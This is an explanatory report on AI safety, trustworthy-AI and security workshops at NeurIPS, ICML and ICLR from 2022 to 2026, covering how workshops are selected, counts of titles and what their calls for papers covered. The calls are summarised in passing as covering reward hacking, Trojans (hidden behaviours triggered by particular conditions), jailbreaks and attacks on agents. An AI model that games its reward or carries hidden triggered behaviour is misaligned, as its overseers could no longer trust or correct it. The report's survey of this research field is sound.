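# Safety workshops and tracks at machine learning and security conferences since 2022

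## How conference workshops and tracks work, and what existed before 2022

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through malfunction, misuse, or the pursuit of something their designers did not intend. Researchers present much of it at academic conferences. Three leading machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each has a main programme of reviewed papers and a set of workshops, which are one-day meetings on a single subject. Separate groups of organizers compete to run them.

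Since 2022 these conferences, and the main conferences on computer security, have hosted many workshops with words such as "safe", "trustworthy", "responsible" or "secure" in their titles. A title alone is weak evidence of what a workshop contains, which may be new research, a meeting of fields that had little contact before, or familiar work under a new name. To tell these apart, readers need to know how workshops get onto a conference programme and what the same words meant a few years earlier.

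### Why machine learning publishes through conferences

Important results in most sciences appear in journals, but in computer science conference papers play the central role. A German Research Foundation report cited in *Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026) found no other field where this is so. In many branches of computer science, acceptance at a leading conference certifies a paper as effectively as acceptance at a leading journal, according to *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination* (Halpern and Parkes, 2011).

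The habit has a partly technical origin. Grudin's *Conferences, Community, and Technology* traces it to the early 1980s, when text editors let authors prepare presentable pages and conference proceedings became cheap. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American professional society, printed far more copies than there were attendees and sold the rest to libraries and by mail. Conference papers became permanent and easy to find, which had been the role of journals. Publishers then began discouraging authors from republishing conference papers in journals, so the conference version became the final one. In Europe and Asia, where no society sold cheap proceedings, journals kept their standing longer.

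Conferences remain important because they publish quickly and bring researchers together. Tapolcai and colleagues point to fixed deadlines, in-person meetings, and companies that want a year's results in one place. Barak (2016), in *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, adds that a conference committee changes with each edition and compares papers side by side, so no small group of editors controls the field for long. However, the volume of papers is overloading conferences. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimate that yearly output per AI faculty member has doubled within a decade, to more than 4.5 papers. In 2025 the NeurIPS main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, about one in four (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). Even journal authors now use conferences to make their work more visible,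 and NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 papers from three journals a place at its December meeting for this purpose.

A conference programme that rejects three in four papers has little room for half-finished ideas or newcomers from other fields, so workshops began to host some of them.

### From proposal to poster

NeurIPS 2026, for example, will hold its workshops from 11 to 13 December in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. Organizers had from 21 April to 6 June to submit a proposal. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by the workshop chairs Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, allows three pages for the subject, speakers and plan, and two more for the organizers, with a limit of eight organizers. The chairs ask why the field needs the workshop now and how it differs from the hundreds that NeurIPS has already held.

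Reviewers then assess each proposal in writing, and the chairs decide. NeurIPS (2026) recruited 353 reviewers, assigned at least two to each proposal, and tried to balance research areas. ICLR (2026) gave each proposal at least three reviews, and its chairs also checked that the same topics, speakers and organizers did not keep recurring. ICML used no outside reviewers. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) write that the two of them cut the proposals to about 70, grouped those by topic, and chose the final list over several video calls. They acknowledge that their personal taste played a part.

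So the list of workshops is curated, which affects what readers can infer from it. Rooms are scarce, and the chairs at all three conferences turn down most proposals. When several strong proposals cover similar ground, Araujo, Dieng and colleagues promise in *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* to accept only one, and Zamzmi and colleagues promise to accept one or two. A surge of interest in safety could therefore produce many more proposals but few more workshops. ICML's 2026 advice to organizers gives "AI Safety" as its example of a topic that has broad interest but will probably not distinguish a proposal, and suggests something as narrow as "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts". Organizers who follow that advice will run safety workshops without "safety" in the title.

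After a workshop is accepted, which happened on 11 July for NeurIPS 2026, its organizers publish their own call for papers, stating what work they want and on what terms. NeurIPS suggested 29 August as the submission deadline and required decisions by 29 September. Each of these dates was one week earlier in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025). Zamzmi and colleagues bar organizers from submitting papers to their own workshop and from giving talks at it beyond a short introduction.

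Workshop review is lighter than main-conference review, mostly because it takes less time and has fewer rounds. Zamzmi and colleagues want three reviews for every workshop paper and expect the process to take about a month. Review for ICLR's 2026 main conference took four months. Authors submitted on 24 September 2025, saw the reviews by 11 November, and could respond and revise until 3 December. Reviewers and area chairs (senior researchers who oversee a batch of papers) then deliberated until 22 January.

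A workshop day is crowded. ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, held in Rio de Janeiro on 27 April 2026, took papers of up to four or up to nine pages, with 26 days between the deadline and the decisions. Its organizers accepted 144. The schedule had five half-hour keynotes, two one-hour poster sessions, and two 20-minute sessions for the 20 papers chosen for spotlight talks, or two minutes a paper. The other 124 had posters. Attendees can learn who is working on what from such a day, but they have little time to examine anyone's results.

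### Non-archival papers, tracks and subject areas

An archival paper enters formal proceedings and counts as published. NeurIPS workshop papers are all non-archival, so they stay out of the proceedings and can be published elsewhere later. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) lets authors submit work that has already appeared at a non-archival workshop, and asks reviewers who recognise such a paper not to mention it. ICLR likewise exempts workshop papers from its ban on resubmitting published work, because workshops have no publication proceedings. Zamzmi and colleagues want workshop organizers to exclude work that a machine learning conference has already published.

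Grudin describes a similar arrangement for conference papers in the 1980s, when they did not yet count as archival and authors could reprint them in journals. One study may appear first at a workshop and then at a conference, so a careless count of a field's papers will include it twice. Tapolcai and colleagues counted only main-programme papers and had to filter their data by hand because many authors list workshop papers as conference papers.

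A track is part of the conference itself. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists three tracks: the main track, one for evaluations and datasets, and one for position papers, which argue for a view. Each has its own call and submission portal, and authors must choose one and cannot switch. A conference can give a track its own instructions and reviewers, so creating one is a larger commitment than hosting a workshop, which lasts a day and has to compete for a place again the next year.

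Subject areas are a finer division. An author picks one from a list when submitting, and the choice helps decide who reviews the paper. The lists change slowly and differ between conferences. ICLR's topics for 2027 include "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", a single entry that groups safety with two older concerns. The NeurIPS 2026 call includes the socio-technical aspects of AI, but none of the topics it names contains the word "safety". Researchers can still submit safety papers there under another heading.

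### What the labels usually cover

Organizers choose their own titles, and the terms they use overlap in meaning. The table gives the usual meaning of six terms, each with an example title from 2026.

| Label | What it usually covers | Example title | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Preventing harm from accidents, side effects or misuse, up to catastrophe in some venues | *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond* | NeurIPS |
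| Trustworthy | An umbrella: interpretability (explaining what a model does), robustness, uncertainty, safety, often fairness and privacy | *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* | ICLR |
| Responsible | The conduct of the people who build, release and describe systems; fairness, accountability, transparency | *Responsible Communication of Machine Learning Research in Biomedicine* | NeurIPS |
| Secure | Resistance to an attacker who wants to steal data, corrupt a model or take control of it | *Foundations of Language Model Security* | NeurIPS |
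| Robust | Steady performance when inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately misleading | *Self-Evolving Diversity-Driven Search for Robust AI Systems* | NeurIPS |
| Aligned | Making a system pursue what its designers or users intend, and deciding whose intentions count | *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* | Neu and Paquette's list for ICML |

Official usage does not separate safety from security cleanly either. The NeurIPS code of ethics lists uses of a technology that could harm, injure or kill people under "safety", but it lists serious accidents in deployed systems under "security", where an engineer would be unlikely to look for them.

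"Trustworthy" is the broadest label. The ICLR workshop in Rio included papers on fairness between patient groups in intensive care, an attack on federated learning (training one model across many separate data holders), methods against reward hacking (a system scoring well without doing the task as intended), and an interpretable model for forecasting road traffic. Most of these papers could have gone to a workshop with a different label. A rise in "trustworthy" titles is therefore poor evidence of a rise in any particular kind of research.

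### Safety workshops before 2022

A few workshops had such titles well before 2022. ICML and NeurIPS each hosted *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* in 2016, and NeurIPS hosted *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* in 2017. The word "safe" became common in 2019, when two annual series began, SafeAI at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and AISafety at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). That year ICLR also hosted *Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness and Assurance*, and NeurIPS hosted *Safety and Robustness in Decision-Making* in December. Araujo and colleagues count 2026 as the eighth year of ICLR workshops, which makes 2019 the first.

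The subtitle of the ICLR workshop fairly summarizes what "safety" then meant to machine learning researchers. Specification is the problem of stating a goal so that a system that meets the goal as stated also does what its designers wanted. Robustness concerns how a system behaves when given unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and assurance concerns how to check and monitor a system before and during use.

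Much of the technical work concerned safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, but some errors, such as driving a robot off a ledge, are unacceptable even during training. A typical remedy is a shield, a component that blocks actions it predicts will be dangerous. In early 2022, SafeAI gave its Best Paper Award to Peter He, Borja G. Leon and Francesco Belardinelli for "latent shielding", a method of this kind in which the system uses its own learned model of the environment to predict where an action leads and avoids paths that look unsafe.

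AISafety was closer to safety engineering, the discipline used to certify aircraft and cars. Its 2024 edition falls after the period covered here, but *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents that edition's guiding questions as those of the whole series: how to design software architectures that people can trust, how to assess a system's risks, and what industry has learned. The 2024 programme committee included people from Audi, BMW, Renault and NASA, and one keynote covered an aviation certification case. One paper proposed running several different models side by side in an autonomous vehicle, so that a fault in one would not necessarily make the car fail. Another examined hardware errors that corrupt a vehicle's object-detection networks.

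The series also covered topics beyond engineering. IJCAI's *AISafety 2024* call invited work on reward hacking, on whether a system will accept correction and interruption, and on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. These were active topics in the small research community that worried about future, more capable systems, and the steering committee included someone from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for that concern. The 2024 call also included questions about large language models, which are very unlikely to date from 2019.

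Unlike most workshops at the big machine learning conferences, SafeAI and AISafety published their papers in CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a free online series. The IJCAI organizers call CEUR archival only in the sense that nobody can remove a paper once it is there; authors keep their copyright and may opt out. ICLR's rule exempts only workshops without proceedings, so, read literally, it might prevent authors from resubmitting a CEUR paper to the main conference. Authors who hoped to resubmit had some reason to prefer a non-archival workshop. In 2024 Pedroza and colleagues received 11 submissions and accepted eight.

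## Counting workshop titles, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 NeurIPS accepted 63 workshops, one of which had "safety" in its title. In 2026 it accepted 102, two of which have it. Including titles with related words, such as "trustworthy" and "security", raises the counts to four in 2022 and eleven in 2026. The share of workshops with "safety" in the title therefore stayed roughly the same, while the number in the broader count almost tripled.

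### The counting rule

The narrow count covers workshops with "safe" or "safety" in the title. The wide count adds titles with "trust", "trustworthy", "responsible", "secure", "security", "alignment" or "red teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its failures). Subtitles are part of the title, and a title with several of these words counts once. Only whole words count, except for "responsibly", which a 2024 title uses in the same sense as "responsible".

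Each share is the count divided by the number of workshops the conference announced. That number excludes affinity workshops and Expo workshops. ICML 2026 accepted four affinity workshops from seven proposals in a separate selection. NeurIPS 2025 had 11 workshops in its Expo, the exhibition of machine learning in practice that runs alongside the conference.

| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Narrow count | Wide count |
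|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% | 1 (1.6%) | 4 (6.3%) |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% | 0 | 2 (3.4%) |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% | 2 (3.6%) | 8 (14.3%) |
| NeurIPS 2025 | – | 63 | – | 1 (1.6%) | 3 (4.8%) |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 477 | 102 | 21% | 2 (2.0%) | 11 (10.8%) |
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% | – | – |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% | 0 | 4 (10.0%) |
| ICLR 2026 | 151 | 40 | 26% | 2 (5.0%) | 5 (12.5%) |
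| ICML 2025 | about 150 | – | – | – | – |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% | 2 (4.5%) | 7 (15.9%) |

A dash marks a missing figure. The title counts cover 466 workshops across eight programmes, of which 10 (2.1%) fall in the narrow count and 44 (9.4%) in the wide count. Only NeurIPS has a series that goes back to 2022, so any claim about growth applies only to NeurIPS. The other two conferences also held safety workshops in the years missing from their counts. For instance, ICML hosted *Next Generation of AI Safety* in 2024.

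The proposal totals are not all counted the same way. The chairs considered 454 of the 477 proposals for NeurIPS 2026 valid, and ICLR considered 135 of its 151 valid. Counting only valid proposals would raise the acceptance rates to 22% and 30%. ICML's total of 247 excludes a handful that the chairs rejected without review or that organizers withdrew. For 2025, NeurIPS (2025) reported 55 workshops in San Diego and 8 in Mexico City in its fact sheet, but did not publish the number of proposals.

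The next table names every title in the two counts, cutting subtitles that contain none of the words.

| Programme | Narrow count | Added by the wide count |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | *Machine Learning Safety* | *Progress and Challenges in Building Trustworthy Embodied AI*; *Fifth Robot Learning Workshop: Trustworthy Robotics*; *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* |
| NeurIPS 2023 | None | *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research*; *Multi-Agent Security* |
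| NeurIPS 2024 | *Safe Generative AI*; *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents* | *Red Teaming GenAI*; *Pluralistic Alignment*; *Advancements In Medical Foundation Models: Explainability, Robustness, Security, and Beyond*; *GenAI for Health: Potential, Trust and Policy Compliance*; *Responsibly Building Next Generation of Multimodal Foundation Models*; *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* |
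| NeurIPS 2025 | *Embodied and Safe-Assured Robotic Systems* | *Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models*; *GenAI for Health: Potential, Trust, and Policy Compliance* |
| NeurIPS 2026 | *Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond*; *Child Safety in AI* | *Trustworthy AI Evaluation*; *Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems*; *Responsible Communication of Machine Learning Research in Biomedicine*; *GenAI for Health Agentic Systems, Clinical Trust, and Future Potential*; *XAI4Science: Knowledge Discovery and Trust through Interpretable Foundation Models*; *Foundations of Language Model Security*; *Trustworthy AI for Good*; *Can We Trust the Judge?*; *SaTQuML: Secure and Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* |
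| ICLR 2025 | None | *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*; *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications*; *Advances in Financial AI: Opportunities, Innovations and Responsible AI*; *Representational Alignment* |
| ICLR 2026 | *Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond*; *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI: Interpretability, Robustness, and Safety Across Modalities* | *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems*; *Advances in Financial AI: Towards Agentic and Responsible Systems*; *Representational Alignment* |
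| ICML 2026 | *Compositional Learning: Safety, Interpretability, and Agents*; *Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond* | *Trustworthy AI for Good*; *The Impact of Memorization on Trustworthy Foundation Models*; *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning: What Counts as Trustworthy?*; *Pluralistic Alignment*; *From Frames to Stories: Toward Reliable, Controllable and Trustworthy Long-Horizon Video Generation* |

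A few recurring series account for many of the titles in the table. In 2026 the three conferences together accepted 186 workshops, with six titles in the narrow count and 23 in the wide one. *Agents in the Wild* supplies three of the six because it was accepted at ICLR, then ICML, then NeurIPS. *Trustworthy AI for Good* appears at both ICML and NeurIPS. Counting each series once leaves four narrow and 20 wide titles for the year. This matters to readers who use the totals to estimate how many groups organize such workshops.

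### Titles that test the rule

A counting rule that requires no judgement will include some workshops that have little to do with safety. The clearest case is *Representational Alignment*, held at ICLR in 2025 and 2026. ICLR describes its subject as alignment between artificial and biological neural systems, meaning whether networks and brains encode the world in similar ways. That is not directly about making a system pursue what its designers intend. Without this workshop, the wide count for ICLR is three in 2025 (7.5%) and four in 2026 (10.0%). The workshop's organizers found 688 papers on their subject among the submissions to ICLR 2026, so a search for "alignment" in papers would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

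*Can We Trust the Judge?* is a milder case. It is about whether evaluations of language models are reliable, and the wide count includes it because its organizers phrased the title as a question about trust. *Responsible Communication of Machine Learning Research in Biomedicine* is about researchers' conduct. Both stay in, since removing titles one at a time would make the count depend on who removed them.

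*Child Safety in AI*, at NeurIPS 2026, belongs in the narrow count on any reading of the rule, but it is less clear whether it belongs with the other titles. It could refer to protecting children from AI systems or to using AI to protect them, and only the first is plainly AI safety. The narrow count for NeurIPS 2026 includes only two titles. Without this one, the conference has one safety title among 102 workshops, a smaller share than in 2022.

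The rule excludes other words for the same idea. "Aligned" and "aligning" do not count, mainly because of titles such as *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Experimentalists and Theorists* (NeurIPS 2025), a workshop about getting two groups of researchers to talk to each other. But this also excludes *Lifelong Agents: Learning, Aligning, Evolving* (ICLR 2026), whose organizers do mean alignment with human values. Counting both forms would add one title at NeurIPS 2025, one at NeurIPS 2026, and two at ICLR 2026.

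Interpretability is the largest omission. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations happen inside a neural network, is a major part of safety research. It had its own workshop at NeurIPS in 2025 and at ICML in 2026, but neither title has a safety word. Researchers also study the insides of models for reasons unrelated to safety, as at *Interpretability for Discovery* (NeurIPS 2026), where the aim is to find new knowledge in AI models. Readers cannot tell from a workshop's title why people submit papers to it. If the wide count included every title with "interpretable", a related form of that word or "XAI" (short for explainable AI), NeurIPS would have 4, 3, 9, 5 and 14 titles for the five years. These totals are higher than the original wide count from 2023 onwards, but they rise and fall in the same years.

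The 2025 figure is low partly because of how workshops worded their titles. The whole-word rule misses *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI*, held in San Diego that year, because "safe" and "security" appear in its title only as parts of longer words. That exclusion is hard to justify given the workshop's topic. The rule also misses *Lock-LLM*, a San Diego workshop on preventing people from copying or retraining language models without permission, which its organizers describe as a security problem. Adding these two would raise the wide count for 2025 from three to five, or 7.9%, still well below 2024. However, the rule also misses a 2024 workshop, *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning*, on attacking and defending machine learning systems.

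Some workshops enter or leave the count when their subtitles change. A NeurIPS 2024 workshop on compositional learning (building complex abilities out of simpler ones) had the subtitle *Perspectives, Methods, and Paths Forward*. Its second edition, at ICML 2026, has the subtitle *Safety, Interpretability, and Agents* and makes up half of ICML's narrow count. *XAI4Science* had no counted word at ICLR 2025 and gained "trust" at NeurIPS 2026. Workshops on algorithmic fairness at NeurIPS in 2022, 2023 and 2024 were not counted, but one at ICLR 2026 was, because of the words "alignment procedures". The robot learning series left the count after its fifth edition, in 2022, which was about "trustworthy robotics". No later edition has had a safety word in its title. These cases show that the count can rise by one or two titles without any new workshop, but they do not by themselves establish relabelling,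 since a new subtitle may reflect a real change of subject.

The official lists are also incomplete. NeurIPS announced 63 workshops for 2022, but the published list has only 60 titles and marks one of them, *Adversarialism in Machine Learning and the Law*, as cancelled. The three missing workshops are *Efficient Natural Language and Speech Processing*, which is listed first in that year's official NeurIPS programme, *All Things Attention* and *Gaze Meets ML*. None of these titles contains a counted word, so the counts don't change. Dividing by the 62 workshops that remained after the cancellation changes the wide share by about a tenth of a percentage point. ICML announced 44 workshops for 2026 but listed 43 titles. The missing title could raise its wide count to eight at most.

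### How the choice of words changes the trend

The wide count combines families of words whose use has changed in different ways, so the table below separates them for NeurIPS. A title with words from two families is counted in both rows, so in some years the column total is higher than the wide count.

| Words in the title | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
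| Trust, trustworthy | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Responsible, responsibly | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Secure, security | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Alignment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red teaming | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the change between 2024 and 2026 comes from "trust" and "trustworthy", which went from two titles to six. Without these two words, the wide count would have fallen from seven to six, or from 12.5% to 5.9% of workshops, while the number of workshops nearly doubled. "Trustworthy" is also the broadest of the labels, so the part of the wide count that grew most is the least informative about what the workshops contain.

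Titles containing "security" also increased, from none in 2022 to three in 2026. Two of those three also contain another counted word, "safety" in *Agents in the Wild* and "trustworthy" in the title of the quantum machine learning workshop. Readers who treat safety and security as separate subjects would want separate counts, but those counts would be too small to support any claim about either subject.

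The starting year also affects how the trend looks. A series that begins in 2023 starts from a narrow count of zero and a wide count of two, the lowest of the five years, so any later year looks like a surge. A series that begins in 2022 starts from a narrow count of one. There were also related workshops before 2022. *Related Workshops*, a page on the website of an ICLR 2023 workshop, lists *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* at ICLR 2021, *Towards Trustworthy ML* at ICLR 2020, and workshops on security at ICML 2019 and NeurIPS 2017. NeurIPS had at least one title in the narrow count in 2019, *Safety and Robustness in Decision-Making*, as many as in 2022.

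The counts are so small that chance alone could explain much of the movement. One extra title changes the share by about 1 percentage point at NeurIPS 2026, by 1.6 to 1.8 points in its earlier years, and by 2.5 points at ICLR. The wide share at NeurIPS rose by 4.4 points between 2022 and 2026. If each workshop's title were an independent draw with the same odds in both years, the standard error of that difference (the typical size of a gap due to chance) would be about 4.6 points. The jump from 2023 to 2024 is larger, at about two standard errors, but it stands out only because it is the biggest in the five years. Workshop chairs choose titles deliberately, so this calculation is only a rough gauge, but it is enough to rule out reading a trend into the narrow count.

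### What to divide by

The number of workshops at a conference depends mainly on rooms and days. ICLR accepted 40 workshops in 2025, up from 20 the year before, although proposals had risen by less than a fifth. *Workshops at ICLR 2025*, by Sui, Alquier and colleagues, explains that the conference had two days of workshops that year and that the total depended on the rooms available in Singapore. A subject that kept the same share of the programme would have doubled its number of workshops. ICLR had room for 40 again in Rio de Janeiro in 2026, and the total stayed the same while proposals rose from 122 to 151.

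NeurIPS expanded in the same way. It accepted 63 workshops in both 2022 and 2025, although attendance was 15,390 in 2022 and registrations reached about 26,400 in 2025. The number of workshops rose to 102 for 2026, with the conference spread over three cities. NeurIPS guidance for 2026 organizers put capacity at 9 to 13 workshops a day in Paris and in Atlanta, and considerably more in Sydney. Over two days, Paris will host 28 and Atlanta 26, so Atlanta is full and Paris is slightly over the stated limit. Sydney will host the other 48. Between 2022 and 2026, the number of workshops in the wide count grew by 175% and the whole programme by 62%, so the wide share rose by about 70%. The narrow count doubled, but its share rose by less than half a percentage point.

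Between 2024 and 2026 the wide count rises from eight to eleven, while the share falls from 14.3% to 10.8%. The count is the better measure of how many days of discussion on these subjects a researcher could choose from, and the share is better for judging whether the conference gave these subjects more weight relative to others.

Including a second site can substantially change a single year's count. NeurIPS (2025) held 8 of that year's 63 workshops in Mexico City, and these included two of the year's three titles in the wide count, one of them the only title with "safe". The San Diego programme alone had one trust title and no safety title among 55 workshops, a wide share of 1.8%. The sites differ less in 2026. Sydney has six of the eleven titles (12.5% of its workshops), Atlanta three (11.5%) and Paris two (7.1%).

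As a share of NeurIPS proposals, the wide count fell from 3.8% in 2022 to 2.3% in 2026. Proposals multiplied by four and a half over that period while places did not increase as much, so almost any subject on the accepted list would show a similar fall, and this one does not mean that interest declined.

Workshops also differ in size, which a count of titles doesn't reflect. According to Sui and colleagues, organizers of the 40 workshops at ICLR 2025 expected a total of 3,685 paper submissions, or about 92 per workshop. A year later, the ICLR workshop on trustworthy AI accepted 144 papers. Safety workshops' share of papers or attendees could be noticeably higher or lower than their share of titles, but calculating it would require figures from every workshop on the programme.

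### What the accepted titles leave out

Conferences publish the titles of the workshops they accept, but not those of the proposals they reject. The full set of proposals would be better evidence of whether researchers became more interested in safety, since it records what organizers wanted to do before the chairs made their selections and room limits applied. Proposals have grown much faster than accepted workshops. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reported 106 proposals, slightly fewer than in 2021. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023) reported 167, and *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported 204. NeurIPS rejected 43 proposals in 2022 and 375 in 2026.

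A little arithmetic makes the difficulty plain. The share of safety titles on the programme equals their share among proposals, multiplied by the ratio of their acceptance rate to the overall acceptance rate:

share on the programme = share of proposals × (acceptance rate for safety proposals ÷ overall acceptance rate)

The programme gives the left-hand side and the chairs publish the overall rate, but one equation cannot determine the other two quantities. At NeurIPS 2026, for example, the same eleven accepted titles in the wide count are consistent with different numbers of proposals with a safety word in the title. If the chairs accepted such proposals at the same rate as all others, there were about 51, or roughly one in nine of all proposals. If they accepted them half as often, there were about 103, or more than one in five. If they accepted them twice as often, there were about 26,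 or about one in nineteen.

The acceptance rates may well have differed. Chairs are reluctant to accept several similar workshops, which holds down popular subjects and protects small ones, where a single good proposal may win a place. If safety proposals were rare in 2022 and common in 2026, the accepted titles would understate the growth. They would overstate it if organizers had added safety words to proposals on other subjects to make them stand out, and chairs had favoured those proposals.

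The chairs have occasionally described the proposals they received. For 2022, Sedghi and colleagues mention many strong proposals on reinforcement learning, and list federated learning, privacy, fairness and causality among the important current topics. For 2023, Lin and colleagues name large language models, and again privacy, fairness and causality. Salim and colleagues mention only that they received more strong proposals on language models than they could accept. None of the three groups mentions safety. This is modest evidence that safety was not among the biggest groups of proposals in those years, although chairs may have filed some safety proposals under language models. For 2026, Neu and Paquette found some form of "agentic AI" in at least 60 of the 247 titles they received for ICML, but they published no such figure for "safety" or related words.

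## What the machine learning workshops asked researchers to submit

The topics that organizers listed in their calls for papers changed a good deal between 2022 and 2026. In 2022 one group of organizers invited papers on the risk of human extinction, while another at the same conference asked for papers on discrimination and leaked medical records. In 2024 most calls were about generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. By 2026 many organizers had turned to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as booking a trip through a web browser.

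### Two ideas of safety at NeurIPS 2022

*Machine Learning Safety* was the only NeurIPS workshop in 2022 with "safety" in its title. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that also runs courses and competitions for researchers, includes it among its past projects in CAIS's *Field Building*. The organizers divided the subject into four areas, which they took from a research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The organizers' ML Safety Newsletter and their announcement of the workshop explain what each area covered:

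- Robustness is designing systems that withstand adversaries and unusual situations.
- Monitoring is detecting malicious use and finding functions that nobody expected a model to have. It includes interpretability, anomaly detection, and the study of Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a network shows only under particular conditions.
- Alignment is building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, although those values are hard to specify. It includes keeping agents from adopting harmful intermediate goals and making them corrigible, or willing to accept correction.
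- Systemic safety is using machine learning against wider risks in how people handle AI. Examples are defending computer systems, helping people form accurate beliefs, and getting AI systems to cooperate.

Robustness and anomaly detection were already ordinary topics in machine learning, but the workshop had a different reason for studying them. The organizers announced that, to their knowledge, no workshop at a top machine learning conference had previously emphasized and explicitly discussed existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They did not require authors to discuss these risks, but they offered prizes for doing so.

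Their claim to be first is plausible because it is limited to open discussion of worries about extinction. Earlier workshops such as *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* (NeurIPS 2017) addressed some of the same technical problems, and researchers with those worries could attend, but the workshops' titles don't contradict the claim.

On 9 December 2022, NeurIPS also hosted an online workshop with a very different list of topics, *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* (TSRML). Its organizers were concerned with systems already in use in healthcare, education and law. According to TSRML (2022), a model can discriminate against disadvantaged groups, leak personal information such as medical records, or give unreliable results when its inputs change or someone attacks it. Both workshops covered robustness and understanding what models do, but the TSRML organizers were concerned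 about harm to a patient or a job applicant's social group, while the CAIS organizers were concerned about harm that could affect everyone.

The TSRML workshop was probably not the first attempt to bring together researchers in security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning, although its organizers described it that way. Earlier in 2022, ICLR hosted *Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, whose organizers wanted to connect theoretical and applied researchers from every field on the TSRML list except game theory. The TSRML organizers themselves mention "this workshop series" in their diversity statement.

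TSRML's organisers also argued that workshops on adversarial robustness discuss attacks without making social responsibility a central theme. Yet their own programme leaned towards adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. The first two contributed talks in TSRML's *Schedule* (2022) are on robustness in graph machine learning and on attacks and adversarial training in reinforcement learning. The workshop's *Related Workshops* page lists almost only meetings on adversarial learning and security. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that the researchers who responded worked on a narrower range of topics than the call invited.

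AAAI's *SafeAI 2022* (2022), held nine months earlier, drew on a third idea of safety, from engineering. It invited work on the architecture of AI-based systems, on continuous verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and its users' needs), and on monitoring systems as they run. Its organizers wanted to treat AI and safety engineering as parts of one discipline, an aim that neither NeurIPS workshop took up.

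### Generative AI in 2024

By 2024 organizers could point to products that millions of people used. ICML's *Next Generation of AI Safety* (2024) met in Vienna on 26 July, and its organizers picked five trends and asked what could go wrong with each:

- Agents with more autonomy could do unintended harm, or attackers could exploit them.
- Models that handle images, audio and video could produce unsuitable, biased or false content.
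- Personal chatbots could leak private data or create echo chambers.
- People could rely too heavily on AI in law, medicine and mental health.
- Knowledgeable models could help someone make a bioweapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Existential risk is not among the five. In the description on the ICML programme, "catastrophic" refers only to errors in sensitive uses such as medicine. The organizers proposed synthetic data, content moderation and better training methods as remedies, all of which a company can apply to a product it already sells. They also acknowledged that stronger safety measures may make a system less efficient. Although the workshop's title refers to the next generation, the organizers said they wanted to improve current leading systems "as they are deployed".

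NeurIPS hosted three related workshops that December. The organizers of one, the *Safe Generative AI Workshop* (2024), began their home page by saying that many researchers believe advanced AI could endanger human society, especially if it becomes smarter than people. They then listed seven concerns, none of which is specific to systems smarter than people: harmful or biased content, adversarial attacks, privacy and security, fairness, ethics, weak robustness on unfamiliar inputs, and overconfidence in what a model produces.

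The ten topics in the Safe Generative AI Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2024) are those seven plus the reliability of models, evaluation, and "safe exploration", for example when a generative model proposes scientific experiments. The list would have suited the TSRML organizers in 2022 quite well. It does not include superhuman AI, which the call's opening paragraph raises, so a paper on that subject would have had to rely on the phrase "including but not limited to".

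NeurIPS's *Red Teaming GenAI* met on the same day, 15 December. In Red Teaming GenAI (2024), the organizers said they wanted deliberate attacks to uncover security vulnerabilities, harmful or discriminatory outputs, privacy breaches, copyright violations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Their call focused more on method than the other workshops' calls did. They worried that developers tune models to well-known benchmarks until the scores mean little, and they wanted evaluations that keep up with new attacks.

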